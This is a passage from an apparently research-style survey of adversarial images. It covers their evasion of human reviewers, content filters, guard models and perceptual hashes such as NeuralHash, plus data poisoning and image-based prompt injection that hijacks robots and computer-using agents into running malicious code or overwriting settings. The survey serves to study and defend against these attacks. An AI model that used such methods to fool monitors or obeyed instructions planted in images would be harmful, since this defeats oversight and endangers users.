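Some attacks drop the pixel limit altogether and instead change colours or redraw parts of the picture with an image generator. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, define imperceptibility for these attacks in terms of ratings. If R(x) is a person's rating of how modified a picture x looks, an altered picture x′ passes when

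|E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ,

where E[R(x′)] is the average rating of the altered picture, E[R(x)] is the average for unaltered pictures from the same collection, and Δ is a tolerance, which they set at 0.2. They recruited 346 people, screened them for colour blindness and collected over 34,000 ratings. All six attacks failed the test. The researchers also found that many earlier papers on such attacks had reported only automatic measures, which predict human perception poorly, or no measure of image quality at all.

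Reviewers who catch some altered pictures may still be of little use if they also flag many unaltered ones. In a small test in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), eight people judged 8.5% of unaltered pictures to be altered. Suppose that one picture in 1,000 is altered, and that a reviewer flags 42% of altered pictures and 8.5% of the rest. For every 1,000 pictures, the reviewer would flag about 85 unaltered ones and would miss the altered one more often than not, so only about one flag in 200 would be correct. This is a rough illustration because the two rates come from different experiments, but asking reviewers to look for faint noise is unlikely to work when altered pictures are rare.

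### Guessing what the model sees

A reviewer who notices an alteration may still not know what it does. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work this out. In eight experiments, they showed about 1,800 people pictures that image classifiers had labelled wrongly. In most of the experiments, participants had to guess the machine's label. The first experiment used abstract patterns that a classifier had labelled as objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Given the machine's label and one other picked at random, people chose the machine's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance.

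Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a surprisingly reliable guide to how machines misclassify. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) objected to how that study measured agreement. Zhou and Firestone had reported that, when people chose from 48 labels, about 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. But a person needed to match the machine on only two of 48 pictures to be included in that 90%. By the same method, 45% of blindfolded people would have been included. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated agreement as the average share of pictures on which people and the machine gave the same label.

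| What people saw | Number of options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, with the machine's label and a random one | 2 | 74% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with the machine's first and second choices | 2 | 62% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns, with every label | 48 | 10% | 2% |
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16% | 11% |
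| Photographs with a patch of noise in a corner | 2 | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface texture | 2 | 60% | 50% |

In one of their new experiments, they replaced the random labels for ten of the abstract patterns with labels for objects that shared an obvious visual feature with the picture. For example, a glowing orange curve that the classifier had labelled "volcano" now had "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives. People's agreement with the classifier fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected by chance. With the random labels, people seem to have been ruling out implausible options by colour and shape, without seeing what led the classifier to its choice.

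The lower figures are the relevant ones for a reviewer, and even those are probably too high, because an attacker will not supply a list of possible targets and most of these pictures had visible patterns or noise. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could identify the target when an attack makes thousands of tiny changes across a whole photograph. Some of those changes are too small to affect what a monitor displays.

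However, very small changes do measurably affect people. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed viewers two slightly different versions of the same photograph, with no time limit. In one experiment with 389 people, the researchers altered each version towards a different wrong class. Viewers might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 brightness levels, they chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time. A neural network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures did so 85.3% of the time.

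The result is statistically solid and helps explain what networks respond to, but it is of little use to reviewers. If each viewer independently had a 52% chance of choosing correctly, a majority vote would need about 1,700 viewers to be right 95% of the time, and whoever ran the vote would have to know which classes to ask about. When people in the same study had to say what a single altered picture showed, they rarely made a mistake, even with changes of 16 levels. An altered picture looks harmless because people still see the original subject.

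*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest test of whether people share a model's reading of an input. In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activity at a chosen stage of a network as some natural picture or sound. Feather and colleagues made them by starting from noise and adjusting it until the activity matched. A model metamer is therefore an embedding match, except that the stage need not be the encoder's last one.

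About 20 people in each experiment sorted the pictures into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from a network's early stages, but their accuracy fell almost to chance for metamers from the last stages, which the networks still assigned to the right class. All ten standard vision networks showed this pattern, and two speech networks gave similar results. Training the networks to withstand small alterations made their metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural pictures.

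Many of these metamers look like noise, so a reviewer would reject them as suspicious. But the reviewer could not tell from looking at one that the network had classified it as, say, a dog. A person can therefore see an input clearly without knowing how the model interprets it. An altered photograph lacks even the noise that would make a reviewer suspicious.

### Harmful content that models miss

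In the opposite failure, a person sees something harmful that the model misses. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents CamHarmTI, a collection of over 4,500 posts that combine a picture and a text. A word hidden in each picture makes the post harmful. In one type, objects such as seashells spell out the word. In another, the people and things in a scene are arranged so that the word appears in the picture as a whole. In a third, slight changes in brightness form the letters.

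Four people who knew there were hidden words read between 96% and 98% of them. None of the 12 models read more than 2.1% of the words formed by a whole scene, and the best read 8.8% of the words formed by brightness. They did better on words spelled with objects, reading between 28.8% and 90.6%. Most of the models had little trouble with the same words in black on white. The paper's abstract gives ChatGPT-4o's rate on scene-formed words as 2.1%, but its detailed results give 0.3%.

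The size of this gap partly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the pictures. They scored candidates partly by how much the performance of text-reading software differed between the full-size picture and a smaller copy, then checked by hand that people could read the words. Both steps favour pictures with words that people can read but machines miss. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

In a separate test, 114 people who had not been told about the hidden words judged between 64% and 89% of the posts to be harmful, depending on the type of picture and the device. These rates are hard to interpret because each person saw only six posts, all of them harmful, so someone who called every post harmful would have had a perfect score. People using phones did better than people using desktop computers, perhaps because letters made from a whole scene are easier to read when the picture is small.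 However, only 17 people used desktops.

The failure lies mostly in the encoder. Li and colleagues further trained only the vision encoder of one open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on such pictures, and the model's success rate on words formed by a scene rose from 0.5% to 89.3%. The language model could evidently use the hidden word once the encoder recorded it. Before the training, the embedding contained too little of the word for later parts of the system to recover, so pictures with and without the word were nearly equivalent to the model. A human reviewer is valuable here because they do not depend on the embedding.

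### Reviewing training data

Reviewers also check the pictures from which models learn. They usually ask whether each picture is acceptable and whether its label is right. Shafahi and colleagues showed in *Poison Frogs!* (2018) that a picture can pass both checks and still plant a specific error, which they called clean-label poisoning. They took an ordinary picture b with a correct label, and a target picture t that they wanted the finished classifier to get wrong. They then looked for a picture p that minimises

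‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − b‖².

The first term brings the embedding of p close to that of t, the second keeps p looking like b, and β sets the balance between them. If b shows a dog and t shows a fish, p looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", but its embedding is close to that of the fish.

Suppose a developer now trains a new classifier g on top of the same encoder. If g learns to label p correctly and the match is exact, then g(f(t)) = g(f(p)) = "dog", so g mislabels the fish. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on 1,099 different targets. One added picture was enough every time, and the classifier's accuracy on other pictures hardly changed. The attack was much harder when the developer also retrained the encoder, because the encoder could then learn to separate p from t. It took about 50 added pictures, each with a faint overlay of the target that a careful reviewer could notice.

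Artists use the same effect to protect their work. Glaze, which Shan, Cryan and colleagues released in 2023, alters a digital painting so that its embedding resembles that of a painting in another style. An image generator trained on the altered paintings learns to imitate the wrong style. In the developers' own tests, artists judged that this had prevented imitation in more than 92% of cases. Nightshade, from the same research group, alters a picture of one thing so that its embedding resembles that of a picture of something else. Fewer than 100 such pictures were enough to corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produced for a chosen prompt.

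The protection is unreliable. Hönig and colleagues found in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that simple, widely available techniques largely undid Glaze and similar tools. Glaze's developers also warn that the changes are more visible on art with flat colours and smooth backgrounds. But Nightshade shows that checking pictures against their captions cannot guarantee clean training data, because a Nightshade picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog with an accurate caption.

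### What a reviewer can check, and what might help

People are good at judging what a picture openly shows, and they can often find out where it came from. Some reviews require no more than that. For example, a reviewer checking an upload whose digital fingerprint matches a known illegal picture only has to decide whether the upload shows the illegal content. Reviewers can also reject pictures with obvious noise. But they can't tell how a model will interpret a picture by looking at it more carefully.

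The simplest way to help a reviewer is to show the model's description beside the picture. If the model describes an ostrich as people riding an elephant, the reviewer can tell that something is wrong without seeing any noise. If the picture's embedding matched the target's exactly, the description would have to fit the target, but an approximate match doesn't guarantee this. A picture optimised only to make a model comply with a request might also get an ordinary description, since the attacker had no need to change how the model describes it.

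A second model with a different encoder could also help. Feather and colleagues found that other networks mostly failed to recognise a standard network's late-stage metamers, and that the metamers people found hard to recognise were generally hard for other networks too. Disagreement between two models would therefore be a reason to look closer. But attackers can target several encoders at once, as Nie and colleagues did, so two models might well give the same wrong description.

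If there is a trusted original, software can subtract it from the picture under review and magnify what remains. Salman and colleagues had to multiply the differences by 25 to make them visible in print. Compression and resizing also create differences, so a reviewer would still have to decide which ones matter. If there is no original, software can still do a first check. GPT-4o consistently flagged altered pictures from four of the six attacks that Fazlija and colleagues tested, though human viewers had noticed those from all six. Some researchers instead add random noise to a picture and see whether the model's answer changes.

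Practice might improve reviewers' judgment as well. In the experiment with patterns that looked like television static, Zhou and Firestone found that people matched more of the patterns to the machine's labels as they went on, although they had only eight patterns to choose from. No one has tested whether practice also helps people with faint changes to ordinary photographs.

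## What can a content filter catch?

A reviewer cannot tell by looking at a picture how a model will interpret it, so a developer might rely on a content filter instead. What the filter catches depends on whether it receives only the user's typed text, the same embedding of the picture that the model receives, or an embedding from a different encoder.

The table shows how each type of filter would treat four altered pictures, assuming that the typed text is harmless, each match is exact but holds in only one encoder, and the filters judge unaltered pictures correctly.

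| Altered picture | What a person sees | What the model processes | Text-only filter | Filter with the model's encoder | Filter with its own encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, but matches a harmful picture in the model's encoder | Harmless | Harmful | Allows | Blocks | Allows |
| Harmful, but matches a harmless picture in the model's encoder | Harmful | Harmless | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
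| Harmless, but matches a harmful picture in the separate filter's encoder | Harmless | Harmless | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Harmful, but matches a harmless picture in the separate filter's encoder | Harmful | Harmful | Allows | Blocks | Allows |

A filter that uses the model's encoder always classifies an input the way the model does, while a filter with its own encoder classifies it the way a person would, unless an attacker has targeted that filter. Zhang and colleagues mention that an attacker might aim to hide harmful content from automatic detectors or to make harmless content look dangerous to them.

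Which filter is better depends on its purpose. To stop a chatbot from acting on a harmful input, a developer needs to know how the model will interpret a picture, so the filter should block an altered picture of a strawberry even though it looks harmless. A filter meant to keep violent pictures off a website, or to find illegal ones, should be based on what people see.

A developer can also run both filters and block a picture if either flags it. This would stop every picture in the table that a person or the model would read as harmful, but it would also block the harmless picture made to trigger the separate filter. It would miss a harmful picture that matches a harmless one in both encoders, and attackers can target several encoders at once.

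Real filters do not always meet the table's assumptions. A filter might use CLIP's summary of a picture while the model uses the patch embeddings, as LLaVA does, and a picture can match a target in one without matching it in the other. The filter also has to recognise the target as harmful. A picture optimised only to make a model comply may not match anything harmful. If a picture matches a written instruction too loosely to trigger a refusal, the match may also be too loose to trigger the filter.

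### Filters that read only text

Some image generators check the user's written request before drawing anything. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes a recent filter of this kind. CLIP's text encoder converts the request into an embedding, and a small additional network adjusts that embedding so that the filter can compare it with sets of harmless and harmful concepts. The developers left CLIP unchanged because retraining it would be expensive. The g(f(x)) argument therefore applies, and no amount of training can make the additional network separate two requests with identical CLIP embeddings.

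A text filter also doesn't examine uploaded pictures. In *Security Risk of Misalignment between Text and Image in Multi-modal Model*, Wang, Ge and Wang (2025) kept the written request to image-editing software harmless and altered only the picture, to try to make the software produce sexual or disturbing content. Two automatic detectors, SDSC and Q16, then checked the results. With one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion, SDSC flagged 80% of the outputs meant to be sexual, and Q16 flagged 48%. Of the outputs meant to be disturbing, SDSC flagged 48% and Q16 flagged 78%.

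A filter on the request could not have caught any of these attacks, but detectors run on the finished pictures caught many. The detectors disagreed so often that a developer relying on only one would probably have missed many attacks. The study does not show how many, because it counted an attack as successful only when a detector flagged the result.

### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

The public release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 included a checker for finished pictures. Its developers published the code without explaining it, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out what it did. The checker converts a picture x into its CLIP embedding f(x) and compares this with 17 stored embeddings, c₁ to c₁₇, each of which represents a phrase. It blacks out the picture if

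cos(f(x), cᵢ) > τᵢ for any i,

where τᵢ is the threshold for phrase i. Three more stored embeddings represent depictions of children, and a picture close to any of them lowers the 17 thresholds.

The code contained the embeddings but not the phrases. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 phrases exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 phrases concerned sexual content, so the checker allowed even unaltered violent pictures. It could also miss explicit content in a crowded scene, because CLIP's embedding summarises the whole picture. Rando and colleagues suggested checking parts of a picture separately.

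The checker also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues generated 15 pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of them. It blocked none of the pictures when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, or an unnamed man or woman. The sample is small, but it suggests that CLIP places pictures of Trump unusually close to a sexual phrase.

An attacker could probably cause such errors deliberately. In CLIP, real pictures score only about 0.3 against a phrase that fits them, so the thresholds have to be low, and altered pictures can score far higher. Rando and colleagues did not test such an attack. It would matter little for a checker that examines only the generator's own pictures, but more for a website that screened uploads with the same design.

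### Multimodal models as filters

A developer can now ask a multimodal model whether a picture is allowed, instead of comparing the picture with a fixed list of phrases. A model trained to do this is called a guard model. If the developer makes the guard model by further training the chatbot it protects, without changing the encoder, both models have the same encoder. A guard model from another company probably has a different one.

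Nie and colleagues found that altering unsafe pictures cut the share that GPT-5.5 detected from 76.3% to 9.1%, and the share that Claude Opus 4.8 detected from 65.7% to 1.0%. Even without alterations, GPT-5.5 missed nearly a quarter of the unsafe pictures and Claude Opus 4.8 missed about a third. Both are general-purpose models, so a dedicated guard model might do better or worse.

### How NeuralHash compares pictures

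Perceptual hashing has the narrower purpose of finding copies of known pictures. A perceptual hash is a short string of bits that should stay the same, or nearly the same, when someone resizes, crops or compresses a picture. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes of known child sexual abuse material, and companies can compare uploads with these lists without holding the pictures.

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would make this comparison for photographs on their way to its iCloud storage service, using a new hash called NeuralHash. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how it works. An encoder f turns the picture into an embedding of 128 numbers. NeuralHash then computes 96 bits from the embedding:

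hᵢ(x) = 1 if bᵢ · f(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Each bᵢ is a fixed list of 128 numbers that defines a plane through the embedding space, and the bit records which side of the plane the embedding is on. Two pictures have the same hash if their embeddings are on the same side of each of the 96 planes.

A hash match is therefore easier to produce than an embedding match. Suppose embeddings have only two numbers and the hash uses two planes, with b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (1, −1). The embeddings (0.9, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.2) are clearly different, but both give the hash 11. An attacker only has to move a picture's embedding into the right region, not to a particular point.

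### Forged matches

Apple had put a version of NeuralHash on its devices, and on 18 August 2021 a programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a way to extract it. Cory Cornelius then used the extracted version to make two different pictures with the same hash (a collision), according to Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?*. Vice's *Apple Defends Its Anti-Child Abuse Imagery Tech After Claims of Hash Collisions* reports that this took only hours. Apple replied that the extracted version was a generic one, not the final one, and that the system did not depend on keeping the hash secret. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

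Struppek and colleagues tested forgery on a larger scale. They used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for the list of illegal pictures, and tried to alter 10,000 other photographs to match hashes on it. They succeeded with 90.81% of the 10,000. Each photograph only had to match the listed hash nearest to its own, which is easier than matching a chosen one.

Most of the altered pictures had some visible patches of colour, which Struppek and colleagues describe as sometimes conspicuous but often hardly noticeable. The largest change to any pixel value in each picture averaged about 40/255, assuming they measured it on the encoder's scale from −1 to 1. That is well above the usual limit of 16/255, but they had not set a limit and thought further tuning could make the changes less visible.

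### What Apple's safeguards would have added

Apple (2021) reviewed how its system might go wrong and planned for false matches. It compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the real list and found three false matches. To be cautious, it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million and set a threshold of 30 matches. Below that threshold, its servers could not decrypt the matching pictures or count them.

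If a library contains N photographs and errors are independent, the number of false matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = Np. The chance of reaching the threshold is then

P(30 or more) = Σ e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!, summed over k ≥ 30.

For a library of 100,000 photographs, λ is 0.1 and the chance is below 10⁻⁶². The chance reaches one in a trillion, Apple's limit for an account, only when the library has nearly 6 million photographs.

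This calculation covers only accidental matches, so it offers no protection against an attacker who deliberately sends someone 30 forged pictures. The attacker would still need to know some of the hashes on the list, which Apple encrypted, and the victim would have to store the pictures in iCloud. Educated Guesswork expected at least some of the hashes to become known.

Apple's next safeguard was a second hash, which it kept secret. Once an account passed the threshold, Apple's servers would use this hash to compare small versions of the matching pictures with the list again. Educated Guesswork points out that this helps only if the two hashes are independent. If the second hash, H₂, were computed from the first, H₁, so that H₂(x) = k(H₁(x)) for some function k, then by the earlier g(f(x)) argument every forged match in H₁ would also be a match in H₂. Two hashes computed separately could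 still share weaknesses if their designs were similar, and Educated Guesswork suggests that Apple publish statistics on how often they gave the same false matches.

Roboflow's *NeuralHash collisions* (2021) mentions a small test that supports the general idea. The company used CLIP in place of the second hash, and CLIP told the forged pair apart, linking the real photograph to words about dogs and the artificial image to words such as "generated". But the forger had targeted only NeuralHash, so the test does not show how well CLIP would work against someone who targeted both.

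As a last safeguard, Apple's reviewers would look at small versions of the pictures, and Apple would report the account only if they confirmed that the pictures were illegal. This step deals well with forgeries, because a forged picture of a dog still looks like a dog. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Vice that forgers could only annoy Apple's reviewers until the company learned to filter out the fakes. Struppek and colleagues were more worried, warning that forgers could flood the reviewers and that a government could add hashes of political pictures to the list to identify its critics. To address the second concern, Apple would use only hashes that organisations in at least two separate jurisdictions had submitted.

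### Matches that nobody forged

Different photographs can also share a hash by chance. Roboflow computed the NeuralHash of 1.43 million ImageNet pictures and found two such pairs, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a nematode worm. That is two in about one trillion pairs (Roboflow gives two trillion, which counts every pair twice). Roboflow considered the result plausibly consistent with Apple's figure.

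Photographs of faces produce more false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), computed hashes for 202,599 photographs of celebrities and found 12 matching pairs that showed clearly different pictures. An equally large set of photographs without people produced none. The rate for faces was about one in 1.7 billion pairs, some 300 times Roboflow's rate. With heavily blurred photographs, the number of false matches rose to 270.

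The reason is that NeuralHash's bits carry less information about faces. If bit i equals 1 in a share pᵢ of pictures, and the bits are independent, two random pictures have the same hash with probability

P(match) = Π (pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²), multiplied over all 96 bits.

A bit that equals 1 in half of all pictures has a 0.5 probability of agreeing between two random pictures. If it equals 1 in 80% of pictures, that probability rises to 0.68. In pictures of faces, 30 of the 96 bits were unbalanced, equalling 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of pictures. With this imbalance alone, the first match would be expected after around 12 trillion photographs, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one after about 70,000. Most of the problem must therefore come from bits that vary together, which they also observed.

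Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel repeated the test with Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which many companies use. PhotoDNA counts two pictures as a match if their hashes are close enough. The test used two thresholds for closeness that earlier research had recommended.

| Hash | False matches among the celebrity photographs | Share of near-identical pictures missed |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical hashes only | 12 | about 65% |
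| PhotoDNA, stricter threshold | 1 | 24% |
| PhotoDNA, looser threshold | 32 | 18% |

Apple reproduced all the NeuralHash results. The researchers had no access to illegal material and compared celebrity portraits with each other, so their results do not show how often an innocent photograph would match a real list. At the per-pair rate they found, a list with about 1,700 comparable portraits would give each new portrait a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, which Apple treated as its worst case. Apple's own test used the real list and found a far lower rate. However, a library full of similar portraits could produce several related errors, and the Poisson calculation assumes that errors are independent.

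Filters without learned encoders can have these problems too. PhotoDNA does not use a neural network, but in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) reconstructed how it works and could then forge matches and prevent real ones, with success rates close to or equal to 100%.

### What became of the plan

Apple paused its plan within weeks of announcing it and dropped it in December 2022. TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023) reports the company's later explanation that it could not scan photographs this way without endangering its users' security and privacy. Apple feared new opportunities for attackers, pressure to search for other kinds of content, and harm to innocent people. Forged hashes may have contributed to these concerns, but Apple did not name them as the reason. NeuralHash is still on Apple's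 devices, and according to Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel the company has not disclosed what it is for.

Having no filter also has drawbacks. In February 2026, the West Virginia Attorney General sued Apple, alleging that the company knowingly let people store and share child sexual abuse material on iCloud. In the complaint, the Attorney General calls NeuralHash far inferior to PhotoDNA, according to ABC7 News' *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*. The celebrity test gives this some support, since PhotoDNA with the stricter threshold produced fewer false matches and missed fewer copies than NeuralHash. But the test counted only identical NeuralHashes as matches, and accepting close ones would have reduced the misses while adding false matches.

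### Alarms that only look false

In Apple's system, a reviewer who saw a harmless picture could safely dismiss the alarm because only the visible content mattered, but the same decision could be a mistake when the filter protects a chatbot. Suppose the filter shares the chatbot's encoder and blocks an altered picture of a strawberry. The reviewer sees a strawberry, records a false alarm and releases the picture to the chatbot, which will process it as something else.

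To the reviewer, this looks the same as a real false alarm, in which an attacker has fooled a separate filter but the chatbot would have handled the picture correctly. The reviewer can only tell the two apart by finding out how the chatbot interprets the picture, for example by reading the chatbot's description of it.

Such mistakes could also weaken the filter, because developers often use reviewers' decisions to correct a filter's errors. If the strawberry picture x exactly matches a harmful picture t, a filter with the same encoder cannot learn to allow x without also allowing t. Careful reviewers who mark enough altered pictures as harmless could therefore train the filter to let openly harmful pictures through.

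### Checking the output

A filter on a chatbot's answers avoids much of this difficulty because it does not have to interpret the picture. If an altered picture gets the chatbot to write something harmful, the filter can check that text even if the picture's embedding matches no known target. A filter on the input might miss such a picture.

But an output filter can only catch harm that appears in the output. When a model describes a picture of an ostrich as people riding an elephant, the sentence is harmless, and a filter that reads only the sentence can't detect the error. The same is true when a moderation model wrongly calls a violent picture safe.

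If the output is a picture, the filter needs an image encoder, which an attacker can also target. Wang and colleagues designed a version of their attack to get past the output checker too. If the output is an action, such as sending an email or making a payment, the filter has to stop it before it takes effect. But the action may look harmless to anyone who does not know why the model chose it.

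## What happens when agents and their monitors read the same image?

A computer-using agent repeatedly takes a screenshot, gives it to a multimodal model with the user's request, and carries out the click, keystroke or command the model returns. A chatbot's user has usually chosen the picture and reads the answer before acting on it, but an agent's user typically doesn't see the advertisements, web images and attachments the agent opens, or most of what it does with them. An altered picture can therefore reach the model without anyone approving it, and a misreading can lead to a payment, a deleted file or a physical movement before a person has looked at any output.

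### A robot sent to the wrong place

An early study used embedding matches directly. Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, attacked LM-Nav, a research system that guides a robot by written directions. A language model first turns the directions into a list of landmarks, such as a stop sign and a white truck. LM-Nav also has a map with stored photographs of each place, and CLIP estimates how well every place fits every landmark. The system then looks for the route with the highest score,

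score = Σ P(vᵢ | lᵢ) − αD,

where P(vᵢ | lᵢ) is CLIP's estimate that place vᵢ shows landmark lᵢ, D is the length of the route, and α sets how much the length counts. No language model has to interpret the photographs, so the modality gap that spoiled early attacks on chatbots is no obstacle here. If CLIP scores a photograph of a bare wall highly as a stop sign, LM-Nav treats the wall as a stop sign.

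The researchers used CLIP's internals to alter the stored photographs so that those along a route of their choice matched the landmarks better and competing ones matched them less. On two maps with ten routes each, LM-Nav changed its route every time. The new routes ended at the place the researchers had chosen in 90% of cases on the larger map, but in only 30% on the smaller one. LM-Nav adds up the scores for all the landmarks, so a very strong match at an earlier place could outweigh the match at the intended destination and send the robot back to the earlier place.

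The altered photographs had an average PSNR of 40 to 43 dB, so the changes were small, but Islam and colleagues report no test with viewers. The experiments used recorded photographs on a workstation, so they did not test whether a robot would drive the wrong way. The researchers could tell altered photographs from unaltered ones with 96% accuracy by adding faint noise and measuring how far the embedding moved, although they had not designed the alterations to avoid this check. The study is mainly of historical interest because LM-Nav relies on older models, CLIP and GPT-3, but it shows that an attacker needs little to mislead a system that acts on similarity scores alone.

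### Patches that take over an agent

Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, attacked agents that operate a Windows computer. They altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the desktop wallpaper or in a picture on a social media page. When the agent took a screenshot, the patch was meant to make its model write one of two short malicious programs, which the agent would then run. One filled the computer's memory, and the other opened a pornographic website. Like Bailey and colleagues, they targeted the model's output, so the patch did not have to match any particular embedding.

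The agents used open models from the Llama 3.2 Vision family, and the researchers had full access to them. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's output matched the program exactly. A patch made for one request and one screen always worked on that pair but never on a different screen. Patches made with 12 requests and 12 screens were much more general. The table shows how often they worked on requests and screens that the researchers had not used to make them, as a range across the two programs.

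| Setting | Same screen parser, least random output | Same parser, more random output | Different parser, least random output | Different parser, more random output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallpaper | 100% | 89–90% | 40–59% | 24–36% |
| Social media picture | 100% | 75–84% | 62–98% | 29–71% |

The screen parser is separate software that labels the buttons, text and pictures on the screen for the model. The patches often still worked when the parser was changed, even though this altered both the labels drawn on the screenshot and the written list of screen elements that the model receives with it.

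In a longer test, the user asked the agent to summarise the latest posts on a social media site, which took the agent up to ten steps to reach. On new screens, the patch took control of the agent in 38% to 67% of attempts, depending on the program and the randomness of the output.

The weak point was the model. One patch made on three Llama models at once worked on all three more than 90% of the time, but it never worked on a fourth, even though the fourth was the base version of one of the three. This fits the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues found with jailbreak images. Part of the reason may be that the whole program has to come out right. If a model gives each correct token a probability p, it writes a program of L tokens with probability

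p^L.

The longer program had 52 tokens. With p = 0.99, the model would write it 59% of the time. If moving to another model lowered p to 0.9, the rate would fall to 0.4%.

The researchers allowed changes of up to 25/255, more than the usual 16/255. On the wallpaper, they faded the changes towards the edges of the patch, which lowered the average limit to about 3/255, but they did not do this for the social media picture. They call the patches benign-looking but report no test with viewers. Someone looking for altered pictures would probably spot some of the social media ones, but few people check their feed for faint noise. The researchers also inserted the patch into the screenshot after the agent had reached the site, so they did not test whether the patch would survive the site's image compression.

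Aichberger and colleagues argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. They also suggest, but did not test, that a patch could spread between computers by making agents repost it.

### Changing a model's task through the image

The attack by Yang and colleagues changed the task that a model performed, so it would suit an attacker who wants to redirect an agent. But they tested it only on questions about pictures, and the attacker's task was an easy question, such as naming the animal in a different picture.

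Their success rate averaged 66% but varied widely by target model. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded 81% to 96% of the time on BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and BLIVA, but only 13% to 29% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, the newest of the six models, all of which are open. The average also uses the best-performing surrogate model for each target, which a real attacker could not know in advance. The altered pictures had an SSIM of 0.71 to 0.73, so by that measure the changes were far from negligible.

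The attack also depends on the exact wording of the user's question. This limit matters more for agents, since a stranger who posts a picture on a web page would rarely know that wording. The patches made by Aichberger and colleagues did not depend on the exact wording, but they required full access to the model.

### Text that anyone can read

An attacker can also write an instruction on the image. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) compared this with altering pixels. Each of its 100 tests paired an ordinary question about a scanned document with an unrelated action chosen by the attacker. The attack required the model to request that action as an exact tool call, the formatted output that makes an agent's software act. Three methods altered the pixels using open surrogate models, and two of them set no limit on how distorted the image could look.

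| Model | Best of three pixel methods | Visible text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the pixel methods, because Chen and colleagues refined the visible text with up to 1,600 attempts per picture on the target model, while the pixel methods got none. Without refinement, visible text succeeded only 4% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5. A fairer test uses pictures refined on Claude Opus 4.7 and then tried on other models. These succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so visible text still transfers much better than the pixel methods do.

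Chen and colleagues suggest that the pixel methods failed because the output space is so large. A classifier with K labels has only K possible outputs, but a model with a vocabulary of N tokens has N^L outputs of length L. A roughly correct change to the pixels can change a label, but it is unlikely to produce one particular tool call.

The researchers also tested OpenClaw, an assistant that people install on their own computers and can connect to chat channels. In a simulation, the attacker tried to make the agent overwrite a settings file that it loads every time it starts. Text messages alone never succeeded on GPT-5.5 and succeeded 32% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Adding a picture containing text raised the success rate to 90% on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers then got a real OpenClaw agent, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, to download and run a script. One misread picture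 can affect the agent long afterward, because the agent treats its settings file as trusted.

Text printed on physical objects can also mislead models. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, put instructions on everyday objects such as paper bags. They knew the system's name but had no access to the target models and did not know what the user would ask. In simulated streets and buildings, they tested ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta on answering questions, planning and navigation. Most attack success rates were above 70%, but those for Claude 3.5 Haiku were between 16% and 35%. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, six models gave the attacker's answer to navigation requests 80% to 98% of the time. The criterion was lenient, since a single target word in the output counted as success, and these models are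 now about two years old.

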